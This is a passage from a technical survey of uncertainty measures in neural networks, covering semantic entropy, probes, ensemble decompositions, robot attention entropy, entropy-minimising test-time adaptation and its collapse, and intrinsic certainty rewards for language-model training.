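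For one of the many estimates behind these figures, identical code returned −0.064 on one machine and +0.623 on another with a different graphics processor. This was a single case, and the machines differed in other ways too, but it shows that fixing the random seed does not guarantee the same answer.

Two of three alternative estimators gave stable results for hidden states of the original size. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then tested all three on artificial data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions and a known amount of information. The estimates were stable and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, but they missed a substantial part of the information, so agreement between repeated runs is not evidence that an estimate is accurate. When the researchers gave a critic the direction of the signal, it recovered 98.7% of the information at 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% at 5,120. Supplying the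 direction also reduced the critic's input to a single number, so the test does not show whether the other estimators failed because they had to search for the signal or handle thousands of dimensions.

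## What is measured instead: output entropy, ensembles and probes

Nobody can yet reliably measure the conditional entropy of a large network's hidden states, so deployed systems use proxies. Most are entropies of outputs, which can be the next word, a whole answer, or the combined predictions of several networks. Others, such as the output of a probe applied to the hidden states, come from inside the network. Engineers use both kinds to warn of risk, which here means the probability that an answer is wrong or, for a robot, the expected error in its movements.

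Researchers usually evaluate such a warning signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5.

### Token and sequence entropy

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Token entropy is the entropy of those probabilities. It takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities, but users of a commercial model may see very few of them. When Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, asked for the five most likely candidates for each token, GPT-5.4 returned only one, and an entropy computed from one candidate is always zero. On a set of finance and law questions, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC of their token-based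 score from 0.621 to 0.721.

Sequence entropy is the entropy of the whole answer, given the question. A program estimates it by sampling several answers and averaging their negative log probabilities. It counts differences in wording as uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but phrases this in four equally likely ways. Its sequence entropy is 2 bits. A second model that always gives a one-word answer, "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, has a sequence entropy of only 1 bit, even though half its answers are wrong.

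Length has a similar effect. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the surprise of an answer is 0.3 bits for two tokens and 3 bits for twenty. Engineers often correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. Dividing can also hide the one token that matters. If a model is certain of every token in a twenty-token sentence except the year, to which it gives a probability of 0.5, the average surprise is only 0.05 bits per token.

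### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues proposed to measure uncertainty about meaning instead. Their program samples ten answers to a question, then uses a language model to check which answers imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions form a group. The probability of a group is the sum of its answers' probabilities or, if the model does not reveal these, its share of the ten samples. The output is the entropy over groups:

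SE = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

If seven answers name Paris, two Lyon and one Nice, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits, however the model words them.

The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would produce a different answer. Its average AUROC across 30 combinations of models and question sets was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This also worked better than asking the model directly.

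The method requires ten extra answers per question, plus comparisons between them. With only ten samples, a meaning with a probability of 0.1 is missed 35% of the time. The program can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, although the question asked only when a television service had launched.

Newer tests have been less favourable. Pawar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 on seven datasets and measured AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62. The scores were usually low because all the samples fell into one group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39% to 99% of the questions on which a model had fabricated something, depending on the dataset.

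Part of this failure came from the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and two answers that differ in one digit have very similar embeddings. An entropy they computed directly from the similarities, without grouping, scored 0.750 instead of 0.492 on synthetic financial texts, and 0.774 instead of 0.500 on handwritten cheques. The grouping had therefore discarded informative differences between the samples. But *BEACON* (2026) grouped answers by implication, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and semantic entropy still scored only 0.595 on its benchmark. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other features reached 0.825 in its best run.

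### Probes for uncertainty

Once trained, a probe avoids the extra samples and adds almost no computation. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. For each training question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and stored the hidden state at one layer and one token. They did not need to know the correct answers. One version of the probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

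The probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. The researchers also tested them on a change absent from training, by adding a passage containing the answer to each question. The accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates also fell. These probes detected wrong answers on new datasets better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, by 2 to 11 points of AUROC, but not as well as methods that sample ten answers.

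Researchers dispute how far such results generalise. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined several detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset that mixes question answering, summaries and texts written from structured data. Llama-2-7B fabricated something in 86% of the structured-data tasks and in about half of the others. A rule that flagged every structured-data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.714 for the semantic entropy probe and 0.746 for the best published detector. The detectors may therefore have largely learned to recognise the task. A simple linear probe did better, at 0.795, but fell to 0.514 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. None of the five methods tested on SQuAD scored above 0.56.

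Some other probes have transferred well. In *HACK* (2025), changing the prompt style reduced performance by less than 5% for probes that detect errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge. Probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) worked almost as well on text from other models, typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their original AUROC. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.837 to 0.943 on a second question-answering dataset, but weaker results on dialogue and summaries. But in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), neither a linear probe nor an improved one transferred robustly across three question-answering datasets that differed in answer format and type of error.

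On this evidence, probes tolerate a change of prompt or author better than a change of task, which is a weakness in a system meant for unfamiliar conditions. *Grounding Probes* also reports that the alarm threshold has to be set again wherever the error rate differs, and that each probe is tied to one model, one layer and one numerical precision. A system that updates its own weights changes the hidden states its probe uses, so engineers would have to keep testing the probe and perhaps retrain it.

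### Ensembles

Total entropy mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which more data could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the world. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% with hardly any data. The difference matters to a system that can investigate, because investigating can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

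An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, usually five to ten of them. Each receives the same input and returns its own probabilities. The entropy of their average prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The standard measures for an ensemble are disagreement for ignorance and the average entropy of the members for noise. Disagreement is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. The table gives both measures, in bits, for four ensembles that estimate the probability of a loose wheel.

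| Members' probabilities for "loose" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Many members, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |

All four ensembles give an average probability of 0.5, so their total entropy is the same. When the members predict 0.9 and 0.1, about half of that entropy comes from the difference between their predictions. When both predict 0.5, all of it comes from the uncertainty about the wheel's state within each prediction.

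Disagreement between an ensemble's members can be measured before the outcome is known, whereas the prediction error that Banerjee and Goan used is available only afterwards. However, an ensemble requires training and running every member. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the split is standard for choosing which data to label, deciding when to withhold a prediction and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

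### Whether the split separates ignorance from noise

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that disagreement measures conflict rather than ignorance. Ensemble members whose predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 represent a learner that knows nothing about the wheel, yet their disagreement is only 0.279 bits. Disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, although a learner with those beliefs has ruled out every probability in between.

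They also object that disagreement depends on where the members' predictions lie, even when the gap between them is the same. For example, two members that predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 disagree by 0.029 bits, while two that predict 0.8 and 1 disagree by 0.108 bits.

A further objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of ignorance and noise. At the start of learning, ignorance should account for all the uncertainty, which would force the estimate of noise to zero even if the data are noisy. In the experiments, the estimate of noise started high and fell as training data accumulated in three cases out of four, although the noise in the data had not changed. When images were shrunk to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the disagreement within the ensembles stayed low.

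One reply is that disagreement was designed for choosing which example to label next, not for measuring ignorance in general. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed it for this purpose in 2011, and conflict between members matters most there. A single inspection shows which member is right if one is certain the wheel is loose and the other is certain it is sound, but it rules out very little if the members are spread evenly. The figures of 1 and 0.279 bits are the information that one inspection is expected to provide, in these two cases respectively, about which member to believe.

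Another reply is to change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) offers alternatives that are computed for each label. One uses the variance of the members' probabilities. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) states that this avoids the problems Wimmer and colleagues identified. Variance fixes the dependence on location, but it is also higher for conflict than for complete ignorance: it is 0.25 when the members are split equally between 0 and 1, and 0.083 when they are spread evenly across that range.

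Variance can also miss disagreement between ensemble members when the prediction is a number. If one member predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability and another always predicts 0, both predict 0 on average. The variance of their averages is therefore zero, but the mutual information, which measures their disagreement, is 1 bit. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues for using mutual information for this reason.

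*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few to cover everything researchers want from them. Like DeGroot, it derives the measure of uncertainty from a decision and its losses. It treats disagreement as an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, but warns that this estimate can be very inaccurate. It also distinguishes a model's uncertainty from its actual performance, which needs an external test. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) instead includes the external check in its definition of risk, as a bias term alongside a variance and a generalised entropy.

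Small ensembles have a further problem. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two parts cannot vary independently when the average entropy of the N members is below 1/N bits. Suppose four members are certain that the wheel is sound and a fifth gives a 1% probability that it is loose. The average member entropy is 0.016 bits and the disagreement is 0.005 bits, and no five members with the same total entropy can disagree more. Most of the uncertainty in a very confident ensemble must therefore be counted as noise. The paper proves where this limit lies for two classes, but for more classes it relies on a conjecture that its simulations support.

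Larger networks are usually more confident, so the limit affects them more. Among image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, disagreement fell to about 20% of total entropy in the largest. Adding ensemble members raised that share. The noise measure often detected classes absent from the training data better than disagreement did, although in theory disagreement should be better at this. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty methods for language-model agents, cites similar results and concludes that an exact split is impossible.

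*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that training can destroy an ensemble's disagreement even when it gives each member the right incentive to predict well. This is a more worrying result for a system that keeps learning, because members that keep training on the same incoming data might come to agree about situations that none of them predicts correctly.

### Questions with several right answers

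For language models, the split matters most when a question has more than one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) defines a model's ignorance as the KL divergence of the true distribution of answers from the model's. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two drugs for a disease. If the true distribution is also even, its ignorance is zero. If only one drug is right, its ignorance is 1 bit. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it can distinguish them. An ensemble does not solve the problem, because two members that are each certain of a different drug disagree by 1 bit even if their average matches the true distribution.

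When a question has a single right answer, a model's ignorance equals the surprise of that answer, which rises as the model gives it less probability. High entropy then signals ignorance, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot give much to the right answer. Tomov and colleagues tested six language models, and ensembles of three, on questions of both kinds. Each score below is the probability of correctly ranking two questions by ignorance.

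| Signal | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA*) | Several right answers (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

These results depend on an unusual standard of truth, a distribution over answers that Tomov and colleagues estimated from how often Wikipedia mentions each one. For example, a model asked for one component of the fire triangle should answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" about 35%, 36% and 29% of the time. A model that always answered "fuel" would never be wrong, but its ignorance would be infinite by this measure. The low scores therefore show that the proxies do not track how well a model matches a distribution, but they are weaker evidence that the proxies cannot predict errors.

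Uncertainty scores can be too low when a question is vague. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often answer an underspecified question consistently according to one reading, although the user may have meant another. Uncertainty scores for these questions were lower than for questions the models simply got wrong.

### Attention entropy in robots

Some robots already act on an internal entropy while they work. *Knowing When to Stop* (Xu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, the kind of robot model that Bai and colleagues trained. One such model, π0.5, plans 50 arm movements at a time. If the robot executes too many of them before observing the scene again, the later ones no longer fit the scene. If it executes too few, it has to plan constantly and may move jerkily.

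For each planned movement, the network assigns attention weights to 968 pieces of input, 768 from images and 200 from text. These weights determine how much each piece contributes to the result. The researchers add the weights across layers, rescale them to sum to 1 and compute their entropy. This entropy measures how widely attention is spread, not how uncertain any outcome is. It reaches its maximum of ln 968, or 6.88 nats, when all the weights are equal.

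Attention was narrow for the first movements and spread out for later ones. On recorded demonstrations, the error of the planned movements rose sharply near 95% of the maximum entropy, which is equivalent to attention spread evenly over 686 of the 968 pieces. The quarter of movements with the highest entropy had 10.4 times the mean squared error of the rest. Across all movements, the relationship between entropy and error was much weaker, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlation was 0.21 after the researchers allowed for each movement's place in the sequence, so the relationship isn't due only to later movements being harder.

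Their rule stops the arm and takes a new look once the entropy has stayed above 95% of its maximum and changed little for several steps. The rule needs no retraining and added about 6 milliseconds to a 266-millisecond planning cycle. The table compares the rule with the best fixed number of movements in each test.

| Test | Average success, best fixed number | Average success, entropy rule |
|---|---|---|
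| π0.5, ten simulated tasks | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| X-VLA, the same ten tasks | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| π0.5, three tasks on a real robot | 51.7% | 61.7% |

The gain on the real robot is the largest and the least certain, because it rests on 37 successes in 60 attempts instead of 31. On the first ten tasks, the rule barely improved success. However, it let the arm execute an average of 18 movements per plan, compared with 10 for the best fixed setting, so the robot planned less often. Xu and colleagues chose the 95% threshold from one model's error curve and used it unchanged on the other. The method needs a network in which the attention from movements to observations is easy to isolate.

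High attention entropy is a sign that a plan no longer reflects the scene, but low entropy does not show that the plan is right. If the network attends closely to the wrong cup, its attention entropy is low and the arm continues with the plan.

### Confident errors

Language models make the same kind of mistake when they assign high probability to one wrong answer and give it every time. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from their aims because semantic entropy cannot detect a misconception that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently. A 2026 conference paper, *Position*, makes this its main objection to the whole field, arguing that current methods cluster a model's answers and measure their consistency, which does not show whether the answers are true.

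Combining signals helps only in part. Pawar and colleagues took questions with fabricated answers whose samples all fell into one group, and checked whether token probabilities could identify them. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these questions had lower token-based uncertainty than the median question without a fabrication. An uninformative score would give 50%. They also trained classifiers on both kinds of signal. The best of their 13 methods on each dataset reached an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.81 with GPT-5.4, and no method was best everywhere.

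A probe trained on right and wrong answers can catch some confident errors, because its labels add information from outside the model. But Kossen and colleagues found that these probes transfer less well to new tasks.

Entropy works as well as it does because training penalizes confident errors heavily. Tomov and colleagues use this to bound how often such errors can occur on questions with one right answer. A model that gives a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.98 has a log loss of at least 3.9 nats on that question. If its average loss is 0.2 nats, it can make such errors on at most 5% of questions. If conditions change after deployment and the average loss rises to 1 nat, the limit rises to 26%, and without labels the operator cannot see that the loss has risen.

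## Minimising prediction entropy on incoming data

A deployed image classifier may receive images affected by fog, sensor noise or a new scanner that its training did not cover, and these images are usually unlabelled. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier on them as they arrive, most commonly by minimising the entropy of its outputs. Grandvalet and Bengio had added this entropy to a labelled loss during training, but there is no labelled loss after deployment, so entropy is often the whole objective. Risk is still the expected loss, measured as the share of wrong answers, but the objective has no term for it.

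### Tent

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer et al., 2020) was the first to adapt a deployed classifier by minimising entropy alone. Many image classifiers contain normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations from each incoming batch, then takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower the average entropy of the batch's predictions. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

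The method relies on the observation that predictions with lower entropy are more often right. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for only recomputing the means and standard deviations. Updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model.

Tent also failed in some of the original tests. When a classifier trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity on another dataset, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was only 0.22.

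### How one step can repair or ruin a classifier

For a classifier with two classes, let z be the score (the log odds) of "loose" and p its probability. Since z equals ln[p/(1 − p)], the push that Ma and colleagues analysed in training becomes z p(1 − p), and a descent step of size η changes the score to

z + η z p(1 − p)

The added term always has the same sign as z, so the step pushes the prediction further towards the side it is already on, whether or not that side is correct.

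Wang and colleagues note that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the leading class. They tried to prevent this by adapting parameters that all the images in a batch share. The effect of sharing depends on which images influence those parameters more. Suppose half the wheels pictured in a batch are loose, and Tent can change only one number, b, which it adds to every score. Suppose also that a corruption has raised all the scores, but every answer is still right.

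| Scores before corruption | Scores after corruption | Push from loose wheels | Push from sound wheels | Average push on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 4 and −2 | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the classifier gives the loose wheels a probability near 1 of being loose, so they have little effect on b. The sound wheels lower b, which undoes the effect of the corruption. In the second row, the loose wheels have a stronger effect and b rises. Once the scores of the sound wheels pass zero, every image raises b further. The classifier ends up labelling every wheel as loose, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

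A collapsed classifier like this has a conditional entropy of zero, the best possible value for Tent's objective. The mutual information between its input and its prediction is also zero, because the prediction is the same for every input.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) showed how common this outcome is by testing methods on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruptions changed gradually. On the easiest streams, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for the same model without adaptation. Recomputing only the means and standard deviations gave 42.6%, so the gradient steps on entropy caused the drop in accuracy.

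### Where the initial bias comes from

Collapse often starts from a bias present before adaptation. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) compares the shares of images that classifiers assigned to a class before and after entropy minimisation. The first two rows below are for tissue images from a hospital that was not in the classifier's training data.

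| New data | Class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

They attribute the failures to the geometry of the hidden states. A change of hospital moves the features of some tumour images across the classifier's decision boundary, where they merge with the features of normal tissue. The boundary cannot move, because adaptation leaves the final layer fixed. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group and draws in more doubtful images. When the bias is mild, as at hospital 4, entropy minimisation can instead restore the balance, much as in the first row of the wheel example.

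Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, measured a similar drift. The features of misclassified images were closer to the weights of the wrong class than to those of the right one. This is nearly true by definition, but the gap also widened as the corruption became more severe.

In vision-language models, the bias can arise when the features of different images become too similar. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, classifies an image by comparing its features with those of each class name. Kang and Guo (2026) found in *CAMA* that heavy noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of different images from 0.79 to 0.92. If all the images have nearly the same features, the model tends to assign them all to the class whose name has the closest features.

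They also prove how entropy minimisation makes this worse. If every image in a batch has the same leading class, then

average probability of that class ≥ exp(−average entropy)

A prediction's entropy is its average surprise across the classes, and the most probable class has the lowest surprise, so that class's surprise is at most the entropy. If a system lowers the average entropy over incoming data to 0.1 nats, the most probable class must have an average probability of at least 90%.

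A separate theorem shows that images with similar features share a leading class if all the features lie within some distance ε of a single direction and the leading class name is ahead of the others by more than 2ε in cosine similarity. An average similarity of 0.92 implies an ε of at least 0.29, so the lead would have to exceed 0.57. This is a more extreme case than the experiments, so the evidence that similar features lead to a shared class is mainly empirical. Across 15 corruptions, the similarity between features had a correlation of 0.91 with the loss of accuracy. Kang and Guo tested Tent with seven models. With six of them, it collapsed on some corruptions and assigned an average of 61% to 96% of the images to one class, depending on the model.

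### Keeping the average prediction spread out

A common remedy is to reward variety across the batch as well as confidence about each image. The system then maximises

I = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

which is the mutual information between the image and the predicted class. In the wheel example that collapsed, the average probability of "loose" was 0.60. The new term pushes b down by 0.08, more than the 0.05 by which the entropy of the single predictions pushes it up. The shared number b therefore falls, and the classifier keeps both answers.

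The same term does harm when the data are unbalanced. If one wheel in ten is loose, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a mutual information of 0.469 bits. A classifier that confidently calls half of the wheels loose scores 1 bit, although at most 60% of its answers can be right.

Rewarding variety in the predictions does not reliably prevent collapse either. Press and colleagues tested one method with a term that favours equal use of all classes, and its accuracy still fell to 22.2% on the easiest streams, below that of the unadapted model. Kang and Guo's analysis suggests one possible reason. If the features are so similar that every image gets the same prediction p, both terms of the mutual information equal H(p) and cancel out. The objective is then zero whatever p is, so it does not penalise assigning every image to a single class.

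Their method, CAMA, instead minimises

average H(prediction) + λ D(average prediction‖π)

where π is an estimate of how common each class is. Suppose π gives K classes equal shares and all predictions equal p. The divergence is then ln K − H(p), and the objective becomes λ ln K + (1 − λ)H(p). When λ is below 1, the best choice is a single class. When λ is above 1, the best choice is to spread the probability evenly. Kang and Guo prove that for any π that gives every class some probability, a λ above 1 leads to a unique optimum that does the same.

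The method estimates π from the first few batches, before any adaptation. The estimate uses only the model's ranking of the classes for each image, because the probabilities exaggerate the bias. The method sets λ so that the two terms influence the parameters about equally, with a correction for small batches.

On small photographs in ten classes, averaged over 15 corruptions, CLIP was 61.2% accurate without adaptation, 62.0% with Tent and 79.5% with CAMA. On the noise corruptions alone, accuracy was 44.7%, 24.0% and 71.3% respectively. CAMA had the highest accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Replacing the estimated class shares, π, with the true shares raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This is a weak test of how CAMA handles unbalanced data, because the classes in this benchmark are equally common and the method pulls its estimate towards equal shares. The estimate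 stays fixed after the first batches. When images of the same class tend to arrive together, the method also needs a memory of earlier images.

Nielen and colleagues reweight the images instead. They divide each image's entropy by the number of classes times the share of recent predictions that match its predicted class. At hospital 5, an image classified as normal would start with a weight of 0.59 and one classified as a tumour with a weight of 3.33, so the two groups would count equally. Across all pairs of hospitals, one network's average accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the new weights. Accuracy fell to about 50% on many pairs with Tent, but never with the new weights.

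Tumours made up about half of the images in the hospital examples, so those results do not show how well the method would work where tumours are rare. Nielen and colleagues did test streams of photographs in which one class dominated each batch. With a short memory of past predictions, their method reached 42.2% on one network, below Tent's 53.0%. A longer memory raised the method's result to 56.2%.

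The decoupled method of Ma and colleagues avoids assuming that classes are equally common. They write the entropy as

H = −Σ pᵢzᵢ + ln Σ exp(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the score of class i. Minimising the sum on the left raises the scores of the leading classes, and minimising the logarithm holds them back. Removing the logarithm helped a standard network called ResNet-50, but it lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer from 53.1% to 48.6% when the model adapted to each corruption separately. Replacing the logarithm with their running average of past predictions, and rescaling the examples, raised the transformer's accuracy to 61.5%. When the corruptions followed one another without a reset, ResNet-50 scored 31.5% unadapted, 31.2% with Tent and 37.7% with the decoupled version.

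### Filters, anchors and resets over long streams

Other safeguards limit which images the system learns from or how far its parameters can move. ETA, a filtering method, excludes images whose prediction entropy exceeds a threshold (2.76 nats for 1,000 classes) and images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones. It gives more weight to the most confident of the rest. An entropy threshold cannot remove confident errors. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) also suggests that the accuracy and entropy of predictions on individual images may matter less to the success of entropy minimisation than researchers had thought.

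EATA adds to this filter a penalty for moving important parameters away from their original values. ROID continually averages the adapted parameters with the original ones. Press and colleagues proposed a cruder safeguard, RDumb, which runs ETA but restores the original model every 1,000 batches. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared these methods on the long streams and reported the following accuracies.

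| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Filter (ETA) | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Filter and anchor (EATA) | 49.5% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| Filter and regular resets (RDumb) | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| Averaging with the original (ROID) | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID and regular resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID and adaptive resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

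Filtering alone collapses on the hard streams. Adding the anchor helps a great deal on the easier streams, but it doesn't protect the model reliably. On the hard streams, Press and colleagues measured 8.7% accuracy for EATA, while Lim and colleagues measured 0.8%. With a vision transformer on the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. An anchor can also slow useful learning. On a shorter stream, ETA was 2 points more accurate without the anchor.

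Regular resets work because adaptation is fast and the decline is slower. In tests on single corruptions, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 12,500 images, while 1,000 batches contain 64,000. But accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that the same interval is unlikely to suit every case. When Lim and colleagues made the corruptions last for random lengths of time, regular resets lowered ROID's accuracy on a hard stream from 16.5% to 16.0%.

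Their alternative resets the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch, the system averages the scores of all images, converts the averages into probabilities and computes the entropy. If the entropy is below its running average, the system resets the layers closest to the output, with more layers reset for a larger drop. On the hard streams, this signal had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Press and colleagues had found another sign of collapse, growth in the adapted parameters, but it appeared only after accuracy had fallen.

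The concentration signal cannot distinguish collapse from a batch that actually contains mostly one class. Lim and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, and in one experiment extra resets even improved accuracy. They chose their settings on a held-out part of the hard streams, and the method also shows its largest gain on those streams. The adapted model still misclassifies more than three-quarters of the images there.

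### Models that produce sequences

Speech recognisers and language models produce a sequence of tokens, and each token affects the probabilities of the next. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, derived the gradient of the entropy for such models. Let Ĥ(y) be the sum of the token entropies along a sampled sequence y, and π(y) the probability of that sequence. The average of Ĥ(y) is the entropy of the whole output, and its gradient is

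E[Ĥ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

The direct term, on the right, lowers the uncertainty at each step of the sampled sequences. The sampling term, on the left, makes the model more likely to produce sequences with low total entropy. Earlier methods often used only one of the two terms.

Suppose a model starts with word A or word B, each with probability 0.5. After A the next word is certain, while after B there are two equally likely next words. The first word has 1 bit of entropy, and the second has 0.5 bits on average. Both uncertain choices are evenly split, and the slope of entropy is zero at an even split, so the direct term changes nothing. The sampling term raises the probability of A, whether or not A is the right word, because sequences that start with A have 1 bit less entropy than those that start with B.

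The sampling term alone can also be enough. If the system scores each sequence by −log π(y) instead of its token entropies, the direct term averages to zero because the probabilities of all sequences always add up to 1.

Huang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. For each recording, they took ten gradient steps on the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, then transcribed the speech and restored the original model. The table shows the average percentage of word errors.

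| Recordings | No adaptation | Direct term only | Both terms | Both terms with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with added noise | 22.5 | 21.9 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| English with foreign accents | 19.4 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 16.2 |
| Seven other languages | 24.6 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 22.6 |

In the last column, the system learned from the 16 most probable transcriptions that a beam search found, instead of 16 random samples. Part of that gain comes from the search. On recordings with one type of noise, beam search without adaptation cut the error rate from 27.4% to 24.7%, and adaptation reduced it further to 23.2%. In Polish, beam search alone had a lower error rate than the adapted model, at 22.1% against 23.2%.

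The sampling term needs several samples per recording. With only one, its gradient was so noisy that the direct term alone worked better. Restoring the model after every recording kept errors from building up, so the experiment does not show how the method would behave over a long stream. Researchers have also used the sampling term to train language models further, where the changes remain in the model.

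## Language models rewarded for their own certainty

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and a gradient step makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually comes from a reference answer or a software test. In 2025 several groups replaced this score with an intrinsic reward, computed from the model's own outputs, so that a model could learn from questions without reference answers. The most common intrinsic rewards measure certainty, and training on them lowers the entropy of the model's next tokens or of its final answers. Risk is again the expected loss, measured as the share of wrong answers or, for harmful requests, as the probability that the model complies.

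### Three ways to reward certainty

Suppose a model answers a question with n tokens, and let pₜ be its probabilities for the token at position t. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas that different groups have used. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The token-entropy reward is the average entropy with its sign changed:

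r = −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ)

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence of the uniform distribution U from the model's probabilities:

r = (1/n) Σ D(U‖pₜ)

Majority vote compares whole answers. The reward is 1 if an output ends in the most common answer among the samples, and 0 otherwise.

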